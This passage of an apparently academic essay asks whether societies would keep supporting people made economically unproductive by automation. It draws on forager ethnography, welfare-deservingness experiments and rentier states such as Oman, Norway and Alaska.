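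An informant may also describe a rule that people seldom follow. "We leave the old behind when they cannot walk" could refer to something that happens every winter or something a grandfather once saw. Accounts are just as likely to overstate care. A man who tells a visitor that his people always honour their elders may be describing an ideal, and once a colonial government has made killing old people a crime, he has good reason not to mention it. Travellers' journals are also less likely to record a daughter feeding her mother than a son killing his mother, so everyday care is easy to miss.

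The evidence that some small-scale societies abandoned adults who could no longer work is much stronger than the evidence for how often they did so. Sokolovsky considers Simmons's survey a vital resource but says it has serious methodological flaws. Baker and Jacobsen add that it has many missing values. Most of the reports date from a time when colonisation was disrupting the societies they describe. New diseases and the loss of land could have made families abandon relatives they would once have kept, while missionaries and new sources of food could have ended older customs. We therefore cannot assume that the rates in these surveys would have been the same a few centuries earlier, let alone in the Palaeolithic.

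### Newborn babies

In the best-known survey of infanticide, published in 1984, Martin Daly and Margo Wilson found reports of it in 39 of the 60 societies they sampled. The sources described the circumstances in 35 of the 39, and in 21 of those 35 societies, people killed babies who were deformed or very ill. Some archaeologists suspect that skeletons of children with birth defects are rare partly because parents did not raise these children, and such killings would fit that explanation.

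Expected return could account for these deaths, since a severely disabled baby was unlikely to support its parents or have children. But people also killed twins, babies born too soon after an older child, and babies whose mothers had no husband to help them. Many of those babies were healthy and would have grown up to be as productive as anyone else. Their mothers seem to have doubted they could raise them, as we would expect from Hrdy's work on maternal commitment. A baby with a serious deformity needs more from its mother than a healthy one, so the same doubt could also explain some of the deaths of disabled babies.

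Infanticide is weak evidence of how people treated disabled adults. Nobody yet knows a newborn as an individual, and Shalinsky and Glascock's research suggests that many communities did not yet consider it a full person. Parents who would not raise a baby with a deformed leg might have done everything they could for a five-year-old who fell from a tree. The survey also records what people in each society sometimes did, but not how many disabled babies they raised.

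### The Ache as a test

The Ache helped each other when they were sick, but some of them had also killed orphans and old people, among them women who had become a burden. Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado describe the killings in *Ache Life History* (1996), which reconstructs how the Ache lived and died in the forest before the 1970s. One man told them he used to kill old women, including his aunts.

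*Why Do Foragers Share* (Gurven 2004) reports that Ache hunters in the early 1980s gave about 90 per cent of their game to members of other families. A hunter recovering from a snakebite would presumably have eaten other men's meat as usual.

However, the records of killing and of sickness come from different periods. By 1998 the Ache at Arroyo Bandera had wooden houses and gardens, and no longer had to move the whole community every few days. These changes may explain part of the contrast. With that caveat, the table shows how well each of the four hypotheses about who receives care fits what the Ache did.

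| What the Ache did | Current output | Expected return | Relatedness and interdependence | Need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed adults who were ill for a few days | Poor fit | Good fit | Partial fit | Good fit |
| Helped generous people more than productive ones | Poor fit | Good fit | Partial fit | Poor fit |
| Killed some orphans | Partial fit | Partial fit | Good fit | Poor fit |
| Killed some old women | Good fit | Good fit | Partial fit | Poor fit |

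The orphans are the most informative case. An eight-year-old boy would be hunting within about ten years, so a band that valued people for their future output had good reason to keep him. Children with living parents produced just as little, and the Ache fed them. The orphan was different because he had lost the people with the strongest stake in his survival. Expected return can explain his death only if it means the return to each individual helper. Hunters shared most of their meat, so no one person would gain much by raising him, even though the band as a whole would.

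The killing of old women fits both output hypotheses. It may also reflect the loss of family, because an old woman has often outlived her husband and siblings. But one man killed his own aunts, so having relatives in the band did not always protect old women. Under Hamilton's rule, a nephew has little genetic reason to feed an aunt who can no longer help raise children. Attachment could have given him another reason to feed his aunts, but it evidently did not stop him from killing them.

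Need alone clearly did not determine whom the Ache helped, because orphans and frail old women were among the neediest people in the forest, yet some went without help. Current output did not determine it either, because adults who were too ill to work still received food. Those who had produced little before they fell ill received about as much as those who had produced a lot. The evidence best fits a pattern in which people outside the family helped readily when the need was brief, but anyone who needed support for years depended on having someone closely committed to them. Studies of contact with Agta children and of food transfers among the Tsimane suggest the same pattern, although neither involved decisions about life and death.

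That pattern contradicts the simplest version of the premise, since an orphan's future usefulness did not save him. But it is hardly reassuring, because if people treated anyone outside their family and friends this way whenever support became burdensome, those without close companions would have the most to fear from losing their economic role.

### Scarcity, movement or low output?

Scarcity is the most obvious explanation for abandoning or killing the old, and some evidence supports it. The Inuit rarely left the old to die except during famines. Shalinsky and Glascock describe the killing of infants and old people as an occasional response to short-term changes in conditions. Simmons thought that such customs began in desperate circumstances, but that some survived long after conditions had improved, especially where people feared the dead or had followed the custom for generations. Scarcity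 also explains the timing of the killings better than the choice of victims, since a hungry band could have given everyone a little less or let a strong adult go without.

Mobility may matter as much as food, as it may have for Neanderthals. Simmons says that among wandering hunters and gatherers, old people went with their families until they dropped, whereas settled farmers could gradually give them lighter tasks. We would expect this if the effort of carrying people was decisive. But settled farmers also stored more food, had more sedentary work to offer and were more likely to own land, so comparing foragers with farmers cannot separate mobility from scarcity, output or property. Moving camp is not the only reason for killing the old, because families in settled villages in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu are said to kill elderly relatives even today.

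The effect of low output is just as difficult to isolate. The most direct evidence for it is Glascock's distinction between active and decrepit old people, but people who become decrepit stop working and become harder to look after at about the same time. To tell which change puts them in danger, researchers would have to compare people who have undergone only one, such as an old man who can walk, wash and feed himself but no longer works, and a skilled toolmaker who still works but has to be carried from camp to camp. Output would be the better explanation if a band kept the toolmaker and left the old man behind, and the burden of care would be if it did the opposite.

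This distinction matters for the premise because most people who lost their jobs to machines would be like the idle man. They would be healthy and mobile, and would need food and other goods made by somebody else's machines, but no nursing. We can infer little about how foragers would have treated someone like that from evidence that they abandoned people who could not walk. The surveys by Simmons and Glascock do not resolve this question, since they classify whole societies by how they treated the old. To answer it, we would need records of individuals that show what work each old person still did, how much help each one needed, which relatives were alive, and whether the camp was short of food or about to move when the others decided to leave someone behind.

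## Do people today judge who deserves help by output or by effort?

Anthropologists have recorded little about how foragers treated healthy adults who did no work, but political scientists have asked thousands of people in modern welfare states about such adults. They find that people judge welfare claimants largely by whether they seem unlucky or unwilling to work. The researchers call this rule of thumb for deciding who deserves help the deservingness heuristic.

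### Why effort might matter more than output

Petersen, Sznycer and colleagues (2012), in *Who Deserves Help?*, trace the heuristic to food sharing among foragers. Anyone who could hunt but preferred not to could live off the others. A man's effort was a better guide to whether he was doing this than his catch, because good hunters often come home with nothing and some men try hard but have little skill. Selection should therefore have made people attend to effort. A skilled hunter could also gain by sharing with an unskilled one who was willing to repay him in some other way.

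The theory predicts that people will not judge by current output, but expected return still matters because effort is a sign that someone will help others later. Petersen and colleagues accept that the theory therefore predicts people will be more willing to help someone with a passing illness but, if anything, less willing to help someone who will always be incompetent, even though neither is to blame. A person whose skills machines had made permanently worthless might seem an equally poor prospect. However, if people respond to signs of effort without working out what the effort could lead to, they may keep helping anyone who shows those signs.

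### Two sentences about a claimant

Petersen and colleagues gave 207 Danish politics students one of three descriptions of a man on welfare. Some students learned only that he received benefits. Others read that he had always had a regular job, had suffered an injury at work and was very motivated to return. The rest read that he was fit and healthy, had never had a regular job and was not motivated to get one. The students then said whether he should face stricter requirements, such as job training. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for stricter requirements averaged 0.57 when students knew only that he received benefits, 0.77 when he seemed lazy and 0.35 when he seemed unlucky. Left-wing and right-wing students disagreed when they knew only that he received benefits, but politics made no detectable difference among students who read either of the fuller descriptions.

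A larger experiment compared Denmark, which has a generous welfare state, with the United States, which does not. About 1,000 people in each country read similar descriptions of a man on welfare (Aarøe and Petersen, 2014, *Just two statements can make Americans and Scandinavians agree about social welfare*). Americans were more sceptical of him than Danes were when they knew nothing else about him, but the difference disappeared when they read that he was lazy or unlucky.

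Each description combines several facts, so we cannot tell whether people were responding to the man's effort, his health or his past work. The unlucky man had produced more over his life than the lazy one, so someone who judged by output would also have preferred him. The question was also fairly mild, because a person can want a man to attend job training without wanting him to go hungry.

In *Social Welfare as Small-Scale Help* (2012), Petersen tested whether people think about public benefits the same way they think about help from a friend. He looked at memory errors, because people tend to confuse individuals they have mentally placed in the same group. Both Americans and Danes sorted recipients into the lazy and the unlucky. According to his later summary, *Social Welfare and Evolved Intuitions about Helping* (2014), they stopped paying attention to whether the help came from a friend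 or from the government. If so, the feelings that govern private help also shape voters' opinions of welfare.

### Effort or ability?

Petersen and colleagues came closer to separating effort from output. They asked 1,537 Danes and 274 American students to rate whether most welfare recipients were lazy or making an effort, and whether most were intelligent or unintelligent. Respondents also rated how angry or compassionate they felt towards recipients.

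People who thought recipients were making an effort felt less anger (a correlation of −0.47 in Denmark and −0.44 in the United States) and more compassion (0.36 and 0.43). Those who thought recipients were intelligent also felt less anger and more compassion, but mostly because they tended to see recipients as hard-working. After the researchers adjusted for this, the largest reliable link between perceived intelligence and either emotion was 0.05.

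This is decent evidence that people don't resent others for lacking ability. It is weaker evidence about output, because how much people produce doesn't depend only on their intelligence. People who already dislike paying for welfare may also get angry first and then decide that the recipients must be lazy. A better test would describe two men who fall on hard times, one who had tried hard and achieved little and another who had achieved a lot with no effort, and ask how much each deserves help.

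### Five criteria

The sociologist Wim van Oorschot proposed a broader list of the criteria people use, which researchers call CARIN after their initials. The table lists these criteria and how each might apply to someone who has lost a job to a machine.

| Criterion | People favour someone who... | A worker displaced by a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Control | did not cause the hardship | Does well, because the employer made the decision |
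| Attitude | is grateful and compliant | Depends on the person |
| Reciprocity | has contributed, or is trying to | Does well after a long career, but has little chance to contribute again |
| Identity | belongs to the same group as they do | Does well among former colleagues, but less well if people with and without work grow apart |
| Need | is badly off | Does well, unless others expect a new job to turn up soon |

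The entry on identity is the most speculative. If only a few people lost their work, the rest might see them as a separate class, but if most people lost theirs, those still working would be the unusual ones.

In *Making the difference in social Europe* (2006), van Oorschot found that Europeans considered old people the most deserving, followed by sick and disabled people, then the unemployed and finally immigrants. A ranking by current output would be very different, because few old people produce much, while many immigrants have jobs. Need does not fully explain the ranking either, since a pensioner who owns a house may be better off than someone who has just lost a job. Old people have also worked for decades, so their high position does not show how Europeans would rank someone who had never been able to work.

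### What past work is worth

In *A Recast Framework for Welfare Deservingness Perceptions*, Knotz, Gandenberger and colleagues (2021) separated facts that earlier experiments had combined. Each of 360 Americans and 400 Germans read about eight unemployed men and said what percentage of his former salary each man should receive. All the men were 35 and had earned an average income. The researchers varied everything else independently, including why each man had lost his job and how many applications he sent out each week.

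Respondents gave about ten percentage points less to a man who had resigned than to one who had been laid off, and about ten points less to a man who was not looking for work. In both the United States and Germany, a man who had paid social security contributions for eight years received significantly more than one who had paid for one year. Four years of contributions made a difference only in the United States. Gratitude hardly mattered, and family responsibilities reliably helped only a man with a partner and three children to support.

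People therefore reward past contributions even when they know how hard someone is trying now. This tendency would protect a 50-year-old who lost her job to a machine better than it would protect her daughter, who never found a job. If machines did most of the work for several decades, fewer and fewer people would have contributed, and this reason for supporting them would gradually disappear.

Laenen, Rossetti and van Oorschot also found, in *Why deservingness theory needs qualitative research*, that people in discussion groups in three types of welfare state talked about control, reciprocity and need, but not about attitude or identity. But Knotz and colleagues found that respondents gave less to most groups of immigrants. People may be reluctant to say in front of others that they prefer to help their own group.

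The value people place on effort and contributions helps explain resistance to a universal basic income, which would pay people who are not looking for work as much as anyone else. In a 2024 OECD survey of more than 27,000 people in 27 countries, those who thought many recipients did not deserve their benefits were less likely to support a basic income as a response to new technology. They were more likely to favour retraining and a tax on robots, which both keep paid work as the main source of income. Even so, about 50 per cent of people who did not expect AI to take their job supported a basic income, as did about 55 per cent of those who did. Many people evidently want recipients to make some effort but would still support help without that condition.

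It is unclear what people would count as effort if there were few jobs to look for. Knotz and colleagues define effort broadly enough to include volunteering, but they tested only job applications. Sending six applications a week would prove little about anyone's character if no employer was hiring. People might drop the requirement, since nobody could meet it, or count other activities as effort, such as caring for a relative. Susskind's proposal to attach conditions to a basic income depends on people accepting such activities as a contribution.

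### Workers who lose their jobs to machines

Americans do not generally blame workers replaced by machines. In *Public support for assistance for workers displaced by technology*, Werfel, Witko and Heinrich told a nationally representative sample about a worker who had lost a job to technology, to a foreign worker or to another American. Respondents considered the worker less at fault when the job had gone to technology or a foreign worker than when it had gone to another American, and they were more willing to support unemployment benefits for workers they considered less at fault.

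Sympathy for workers does not always lead people to want the government to act. Ladreit (2022) found in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* that a story about automation did not increase Americans' support for government intervention. Her respondents did not consider automation particularly unfair to workers and thought firms were justified in automating. They may have seen losing a job to a machine as bad luck for which nobody was responsible.

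Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. Among those who had not read a political statement about automation and AI, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene on the issue. Reading a pessimistic statement about lost jobs and worse working conditions raised this share by 6.7 percentage points, and reading an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Intervention could also mean regulating technology companies or funding education, so not all of the 64 per cent were asking for payments to displaced workers.

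Some of this support comes from people who are not worried about themselves. For *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia had 1,041 British adults complete three office tasks in July 2023 and encouraged about half of them to use ChatGPT. Those encouraged to use it became no more afraid of losing their jobs, but they expressed more support for progressive social policies than the others did. The researchers suggest that these participants expected to benefit from AI and were concerned about people who would not. This is plausible, but the researchers proposed the explanation after planning the study, and the AI systems of 2023 were much less capable than today's. Fear for one's own job may matter too. Among 1,498 British workers in *What is Work For?* (2026), those over 41 who valued work for its contribution to the community favoured redistribution more if they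 feared that AI would replace them. The difference was modest, at 0.18 standard deviations, and fear may not have caused it.

Graduates may get less sympathy than other workers. For *Welfare State Deservingness in the Era of Mass Higher Education*, Diessner, Durazzi and colleagues (2026) showed 3,916 Americans pairs of people who had recently lost their jobs and asked which of the two should receive more income support. A degree reduced a person's chance of being chosen by 10 percentage points. The effect was larger among respondents who believed that graduates find new jobs more easily. It also grew when the researchers told respondents how computers and related technology had benefited graduates in recent decades. If AI now eliminates graduate jobs, voters who still believe that graduates can easily find work may be slow to help them.

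How suddenly someone falls into need could also affect sympathy. *Need, Compassion, and Support for Social Welfare* reports four studies in which sudden misfortune, such as losing a job, increased compassion independently of how poor the person was. Someone who had just lost a good salary to a machine would benefit from this effect, but someone who had been poor for 20 years might not. Foragers' readiness to feed the sick for a few days may reflect a similar difference between sudden and lasting need.

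The experiments on individual claimants took place in countries where most adults have jobs, so respondents could assume that a healthy claimant could find one. None of them tested how people would judge a neighbour who was never expected to work again because machines did almost all the work. Such a neighbour would have had no control over losing their job but also could not contribute in future, and it is hard to predict how much weight people would give to each of these facts.

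### Evolution or culture?

Petersen and colleagues analyzed surveys from 49 countries. In 48 of them, people who thought laziness caused poverty were significantly more opposed to government efforts to reduce it. If people learn this deservingness heuristic from their culture, it should be strongest where the culture prizes individual success or where benefits are means-tested, so that officials check whether each claimant is in need. But many of these countries are neither especially individualistic nor reliant on means-tested benefits. Van Oorschot likewise found that how strictly Europeans set conditions on help was unrelated to their country's type of welfare system or its welfare spending.

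He did find that people were stricter in poorer countries, in countries where they had less trust in each other and in public institutions, and in countries with lower unemployment. Perhaps it is easier to believe that an unemployed person is lazy when almost everyone else has a job. If so, mass unemployment could make people more lenient, but a comparison between countries cannot show that attitudes within a country would change this way.

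The evidence fits the view that most people judge welfare recipients by effort, but that culture influences how much effort they assume recipients make. Americans in Aarøe and Petersen's experiment were more likely than Danes to associate welfare with laziness, but reacted much as Danes did once they had information about the man receiving it. *Who Cares If They Need Help?* reports that the influence of deservingness on welfare opinions also depends on how strongly people believe in helping others in need, which challenges the view that it affects everyone equally.

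A pattern that appears in 48 countries need not have evolved. People could learn the heuristic from schools and employers, which reward effort in nearly all modern countries. Petersen and colleagues found that people with stronger feelings about welfare recipients answered questions about welfare faster, whereas people with stronger political views did not. They interpret this as evidence of an evolved response, but well-practised habits are also quick. Their full statistical model also explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in speed.

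Modern institutions would not explain evidence from small-scale societies and from children as easily. Petersen and colleagues cite experiments in which people in small-scale societies, and very young children elsewhere, were good at detecting cheats. But noticing that someone has taken a benefit without meeting its conditions is different from deciding that a hungry person does not deserve food. The evidence that people evolved an ability to spot cheats is therefore stronger than the evidence that opinions about welfare evolved with it.

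If automation left few people with jobs, a learned work ethic could weaken within a generation or two, but an evolved suspicion of idle people would persist and might attach itself to other signs of effort. Petersen warns against relying on these intuitions to guide modern policy, because the solutions that seem right to us may be ones that worked for our ancestors.

### Approving of help and paying for it

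People can be much more generous in surveys than in their behaviour. After asking their questions about AI, Battiston and colleagues offered respondents a choice of real online petitions that called for politicians to promote the technology, protect workers from it or do both. Almost 43 per cent said they would sign one, but only about 3 per cent of the sample did. Signing was free and took only a minute or two, whereas higher taxes to support displaced workers would cost people much more. But many people may doubt that petitions achieve anything, so failing to sign one is weak evidence that they would refuse to pay those taxes.

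In *Deservingness heuristics drive redistributive choices, but weights on recipient effort vary*, participants could give money they had earned to recipients who differed in income and effort. When they had clear information about effort, most of them considered both need and effort, though they differed in how much weight they gave to effort. This gives some reason for optimism, because people will pay something to help others and they apply roughly the standards they express in surveys. But giving away part of one's earnings in an experiment is a small, brief sacrifice compared with supporting someone for life.

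Taxpayers in many countries make lasting sacrifices for people they will never meet. Petersen and colleagues cite research showing that how lazy people think welfare recipients are helps explain how much countries spend on welfare and how much their citizens approve of it. The influence could also run the other way, since people may come to think better of recipients in a country that has long supported them. These taxpayers also have reason to think they might need the same benefits one day. In a largely automated economy, the owners of highly profitable machines might pay most of the taxes, and they would have much less reason to expect to need those benefits.

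## Does evidence from small groups apply to states and automated economies?

States and firms might also lose their reasons to support people, no matter how kind the individuals inside them are. Studies of foragers provide only indirect evidence about this possibility. Oil-rich states are a closer comparison, because their governments already depend on income that few of their citizens produce.

### Why institutions look after people

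Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep economies and governments working for them. People do so deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. They also do so without intending to, because firms make what people have money to buy, and most people have money because firms need their work. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP.

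States also need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictatorship has a reason to build schools if it wants a productive workforce. Kulveit and colleagues point to South Korea and Taiwan, where investment in education helped bring about democracy after two generations. Dictators need people to staff the police and the army, and those people can refuse to shoot at a crowd. If machines did all this work, elections might continue, but Kulveit and colleagues expect them to matter less, because the government would lose little by ignoring voters and would have less to fear from protests.

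Kulveit and colleagues think that having the state tax the machines and pay everyone an income would shift the problem rather than solve it. A government that relies on taxes from its citizens' work has to keep them productive and cooperative. If citizens rely on government payments instead, they have to keep the government willing to pay, which gives it economic leverage over them.

Drago and Laine give two reasons why powerful organisations look after people: people earn them money and can threaten their hold on power. One objection is that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine answer that parents may well want them, but the state would have little reason to fund schools, and parents without jobs could not pay the fees. Their second reason leaves some room for hope, since people can threaten a government without producing anything.

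### Kindness under competition

Kind people run many firms, but competition limits what they can do. Suppose ten firms make the same product. Nine keep their staff out of loyalty and charge £10, while the tenth replaces its staff with machines and charges £7. Customers who choose the cheaper product need not be unkind, and may not know how the firms treat their workers. The nine loyal firms lose sales until they automate too or close, so the least loyal firm determines the outcome even though most are loyal.

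In the Scientific American article *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, the biologist Bush (2023) applies this reasoning to countries. He imagines two countries run by AI, in which people no longer contribute much. One devotes itself to its people's pleasures. The other spends less on its people and more on resources and technology, so it becomes more powerful and might take over the first. It might eventually dispense with its own people. Bush concludes that humans should try to keep an economic role.

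Drago and Laine give a historical example from *Anarchy as Architect*, by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot-riding warriors could have bronze weapons, and they held power. Iron made it possible to arm large numbers of ordinary men, and power then became less concentrated and inequality fell. Military technology can presumably also make ordinary people less important.

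How far a generous country would fall behind its rivals depends on the share of output it spends on its people. Suppose two countries start out equal, each reinvests whatever it does not spend on its people, and a country that reinvested everything would grow by 10 per cent a year. If one country spends 20 per cent of its output on its people, it grows by 8 per cent a year, and a rival that spends nothing is nearly twice as large after 35 years. If it spends only 1 per cent, the rival is about 3 per cent larger after 35 years and needs more than 750 years to become twice as large. Many other things affect which states survive over such a long period.

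Since 1945, countries have also rarely conquered and absorbed one another, even though they differ enormously in wealth and military strength. Selection between states is therefore a real concern if support is expensive and wars of conquest are common, but much less of one if support is cheap and small states can defend themselves or find allies.

Personal kindness has influenced states mainly through the people who work for them. A clerk can overlook a missed deadline, and a soldier can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this discretion keeps institutions tied to human values. The evidence about care also applies most directly to governments when officials have this discretion, because an official who meets a distressed person may respond much as a forager would. If a state replaced its clerks and soldiers with machines, kindness would lose this influence even if people were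 just as kind.

### Is income from AI like income from oil?

A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource such as oil and taxes its people's work very little. Drago and Laine think that AI could put many governments in this position. Like oil, AI takes a lot of capital to develop, is likely to be controlled by a few organisations, and can bring in money without the work of most of the population. They call the result the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, the tendency of resource-rich countries to do worse than others.

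One of their examples is the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has untapped minerals worth over $24 trillion while nearly three-quarters of its people live on less than $2.15 a day. This is weak evidence for their argument, because untapped minerals earn the government nothing and the World Bank, in the passage they quote, blames the poverty on war, instability and authoritarian rule.

Research on oil gives them better support. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013), a review of the field, concludes that oil wealth makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. Oil wealth is also associated with the outbreak of violent conflict in some poorer countries.

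In 2011, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the claim about authoritarian governments, having found no sign in data going back to 1800 that resource wealth prevented democracy. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the effect had changed over time. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil did so at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to the 1970s, when governments in most oil-exporting developing countries took control of the industry. Until then, foreign companies had kept most of the profits.

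This suggests that oil helps authoritarian rulers when they control the income from it. Private companies own most of the leading AI systems, so the comparison with modern oil states fits best if governments tax these companies heavily or take them over. If the companies keep most of the profits, people may have more to fear from the companies' owners than from a government that no longer needs taxpayers.

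It is less clear whether oil makes governments neglect their people. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, report that most studies find worse health and education in resource-rich countries. But most of these studies compare countries with similar GDP per head. Oil can raise a poor country's GDP very quickly, so this method compares newly rich countries with ones that have had much longer to use their wealth to build schools and hospitals. The few studies that try to avoid this problem find that resources improve health and education.

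Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil because it will not run out and could replace soldiers and officials as well as workers. But the effect may be weaker in countries that are already democratic. They cite research showing that countries that were fairly democratic when they discovered oil did not become less so, and many leading AI companies are in the United States, which has long been a democracy.

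### Why Oman built schools

Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Yet Eibl and Hertog report that child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell from 263 to 109. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's small circle keeps the oil money, and most people live in abject poverty.

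Oman was once heading the same way. In 1968, its ruler, Sultan Said, spent 75 per cent of the budget on defence, 1.3 per cent on health and 0.8 per cent on education. He thought schooling would encourage rebellion, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." But a rebellion had already begun in the south, partly because people could see that the country remained poor while its oil income grew. By 1970, the rebels were gaining ground, and another movement was organising in the rest of the country.

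In July 1970, Said's son Qaboos overthrew him with British support. Both Qaboos and the British believed that development would prevent a revolution. The number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973, and the number of pupils rose from 750 to 10,000 in the first six months. Qaboos also kept increasing military spending, because there was enough oil money for both.

Eibl and Hertog then tested this explanation on data from around the world. In oil-rich countries where a mass movement tried to take over the central government, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than in oil-rich countries without one. The results for primary schools were mixed. Separatist movements did not have this effect, and neither did threats to governments in countries with little oil, which had less money to spend on winning people over.

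Qaboos needed most Omanis to stay out of the rebellion, even though he did not need their work. The case counts against the idea that states support only productive people, but it fits Drago and Laine's view that people need some kind of power over their rulers. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect anyone in an automated state, because surveillance could detect nearly all serious opposition and armed drones could defeat it. They also expect that a government could buy off its opponents and later go back to repressing them.

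Eibl and Hertog are more hopeful about how long such support lasts, because cutting popular programmes gives opponents a cause to rally around. The army had defeated Oman's southern rebels by 1976, yet child deaths continued to fall for decades, which supports their view. But Qaboos may still have worried about the next rebellion, so we cannot tell from Oman what a ruler with nothing to fear would do.

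### Who benefits in the Gulf

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose taxing the use of AI models, partly to prevent governments from losing interest in their citizens. As a warning, they say that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where 13.6 and 10.1 per cent of citizens were poor in 2021, according to the United Nations commission for Western Asia (ESCWA, *Poverty in the GCC countries*, 2023). In Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, the figure was below 2 per cent.

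Most of the people ESCWA counts as poor are not in abject poverty either. Its poverty line for Oman was $971 a month per household, according to OGN News' *3.3 million GCC nationals live in poverty, says ESCWA* (2023). Oman Observer's *Oman hits zero poverty as SDG progress gains pace* reports that Oman's statistics office puts the share of people living on less than $1.25 a day at zero. That figure is official and the threshold is very low, but the figure would have to be enormously wrong for the claim about most Omanis to be true. Still, one in seven Saudi citizens was poor, even though the state is very rich.

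Oman also supports many people who do no paid work. According to the ILO, the United Nations labour agency, its new social protection law guarantees an old-age pension that does not depend on past contributions, and gives benefits to all children and disabled people. Oman Observer's *Oman’s social protection system serves 3.3 million* reports that about 1.55 million people were receiving benefits at the end of January 2026. About 95 per cent of them were children, old people or disabled people. Omanis cannot vote their sultan out, so the need to win elections does not explain this support, though the sultan may still want to keep people content.

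The ESCWA figures leave out foreigners, who made up 44 per cent of Saudi Arabia's population and 68 per cent of Kuwait's in 2024, according to GLMM's *Total population and percentage of nationals and non-nationals in GCC countries*. Gulf News' *Nearly half of GCC jobs face disruption within 20 years, officials warn* reports that 19 million of the 24.6 million workers in the six Gulf monarchies were foreign in mid-2024.

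Migration Information Source's *As the Gulf Region Seeks a Pivot* describes how Gulf rulers secured citizens' loyalty with well-paid government jobs, public services and subsidies, while excluding foreigners from the oil wealth. In 2012, Saudi men earned two to seven times as much as foreign men in the same type of job. Under the kafala system, a foreign worker's right to stay depends on a local sponsor, usually the employer, who may also control whether the worker can change jobs. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that many migrants in Saudi Arabia work in conditions that amount to forced labour. Some die in avoidable accidents that the authorities wrongly record as natural deaths and do not investigate.

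Gulf states support people mainly because they are citizens. If the states rewarded output instead, these migrants would be among the first to benefit. A Saudi with an undemanding government job may be the closest equivalent today to someone who lives on the output of machines, except that people whom the state treats badly do much of the work.

The migrants' situation also casts doubt on Duvenaud's remark that life can only get so bad when you're needed. Gulf employers need migrant workers, but they can usually replace any one of them, and a worker who could lose the right to stay has little bargaining power. Citizenship protects people better than work does in the Gulf, but governments decide who counts as a citizen. Gulf rulers have restricted citizenship partly because each new citizen would be entitled to a share of the oil money. A state with an automated economy might restrict citizenship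 for the same reason.

### Norway and Alaska

Norway has a generous welfare state and an oil fund worth $2.2 trillion, according to *Norway raises oil, gas revenue forecast to $78 billion for 2026* (Thorsson, 2026). In the Norwegian Ministry of Energy's *Revised national budget 2026* (2026), the energy minister says that the petroleum belongs to the Norwegian people and that income from it helps finance the welfare state. Norway shows that a government can receive a large income from resources and still provide for its people.

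However, the Norwegian state still needs its people's work. According to the government's *Fiscal policy in 2026*, money from the fund covers 26.8 per cent of central government spending, up from 21.5 per cent in 2024. Most of the rest comes from taxes and other ordinary revenue, so a collapse in employment would be very expensive for the government. The OECD economist Blöchliger describes a growing debate in Norway about whether to limit how much spending the fund finances. Norway is good evidence that a strong democracy can share a windfall, but it does not show what a democracy would do if hardly anyone paid income tax.

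Alaska pays part of its oil wealth directly to residents, including children. Fortune (2025) reports that the state's fund was worth $83 billion and that each person would receive $1,000 that year. In May 2026, state legislators agreed on another $1,000, plus $200 towards energy costs, according to KSTK (2026).

Alaskans don't have to show effort or need to receive the money, because they treat it as their share of something they own. This may spare them the suspicion that idle welfare claimants face. But nobody can live on $1,200 a year, so Alaska has never tested whether people would pay each other a full income on the same terms. The fund holds roughly $110,000 for each resident. If it could safely pay out 4 per cent a year, and all of that went to residents, each would receive about $4,400.

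### Children and pensioners in rich countries

Rich countries already support many people who are not working. The National Transfer Accounts, an international research project led by the economists Ronald Lee and Andrew Mason, estimate how much people of each age earn, consume, give and receive. In rich countries, people typically earn more from work than they consume only between their mid-twenties and about age 60. Someone who lives to 85 therefore consumes more than they earn for about 50 years.

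Parents pay for much of what children consume, and taxpayers pay for most of their schooling. Support for old people varies more between countries. In Sweden, public pensions and services cover most of what old people need beyond their earnings, whereas Americans rely more on their own savings and property. A retired American living on her savings isn't being supported by others, so these 50 years are not all evidence of generosity.

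The transfers could mean that modern societies support people regardless of what they produce. They could also be payments for work at other ages, since children will become taxpayers and most pensioners used to be taxpayers. Pensioners and parents can also vote for these transfers. Most spending on children and the old fits both interpretations, as does the way foragers feed healthy children.

People severely disabled from birth provide a better test. Many of them will never do paid work, and there are too few of them to swing most elections, yet rich countries usually pay for their care. In Oman, where votes matter much less, about 50,000 disabled people receive benefits. Disabled people's relatives may have political influence, and voters may want the same protection for any disabled child they might have. But neither explanation depends on what disabled people themselves will produce.

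If governments support children and pensioners in return for their future or past work, automation would weaken the case for supporting children sooner. Governments would have less reason to educate children as soon as they stopped expecting them to become taxpayers, while the belief that pensioners have earned their support would fade more slowly. Voters could protect both groups for as long as elections still decided who governed.

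### Return falls, and so does the cost

Automation would change the conditions that give people reasons to help one another. The table shows how these conditions would change under each of the main evolutionary explanations of care.

| Reason to help | What automation changes | Probable effect on help |
|---|---|---|
| Kinship | Relatives are as closely related as before, and helping them costs less | More help within families that have an income |
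| Reciprocity | People without work can return fewer goods, but they can still return company and favours | Less help from those who want goods or labour in return |
| Risk pooling | Many people lose their income at once | Fails among workers, but could work between workers and owners |
| Interdependence | Owners no longer rely on workers | Less help from owners, but little change among family and friends |
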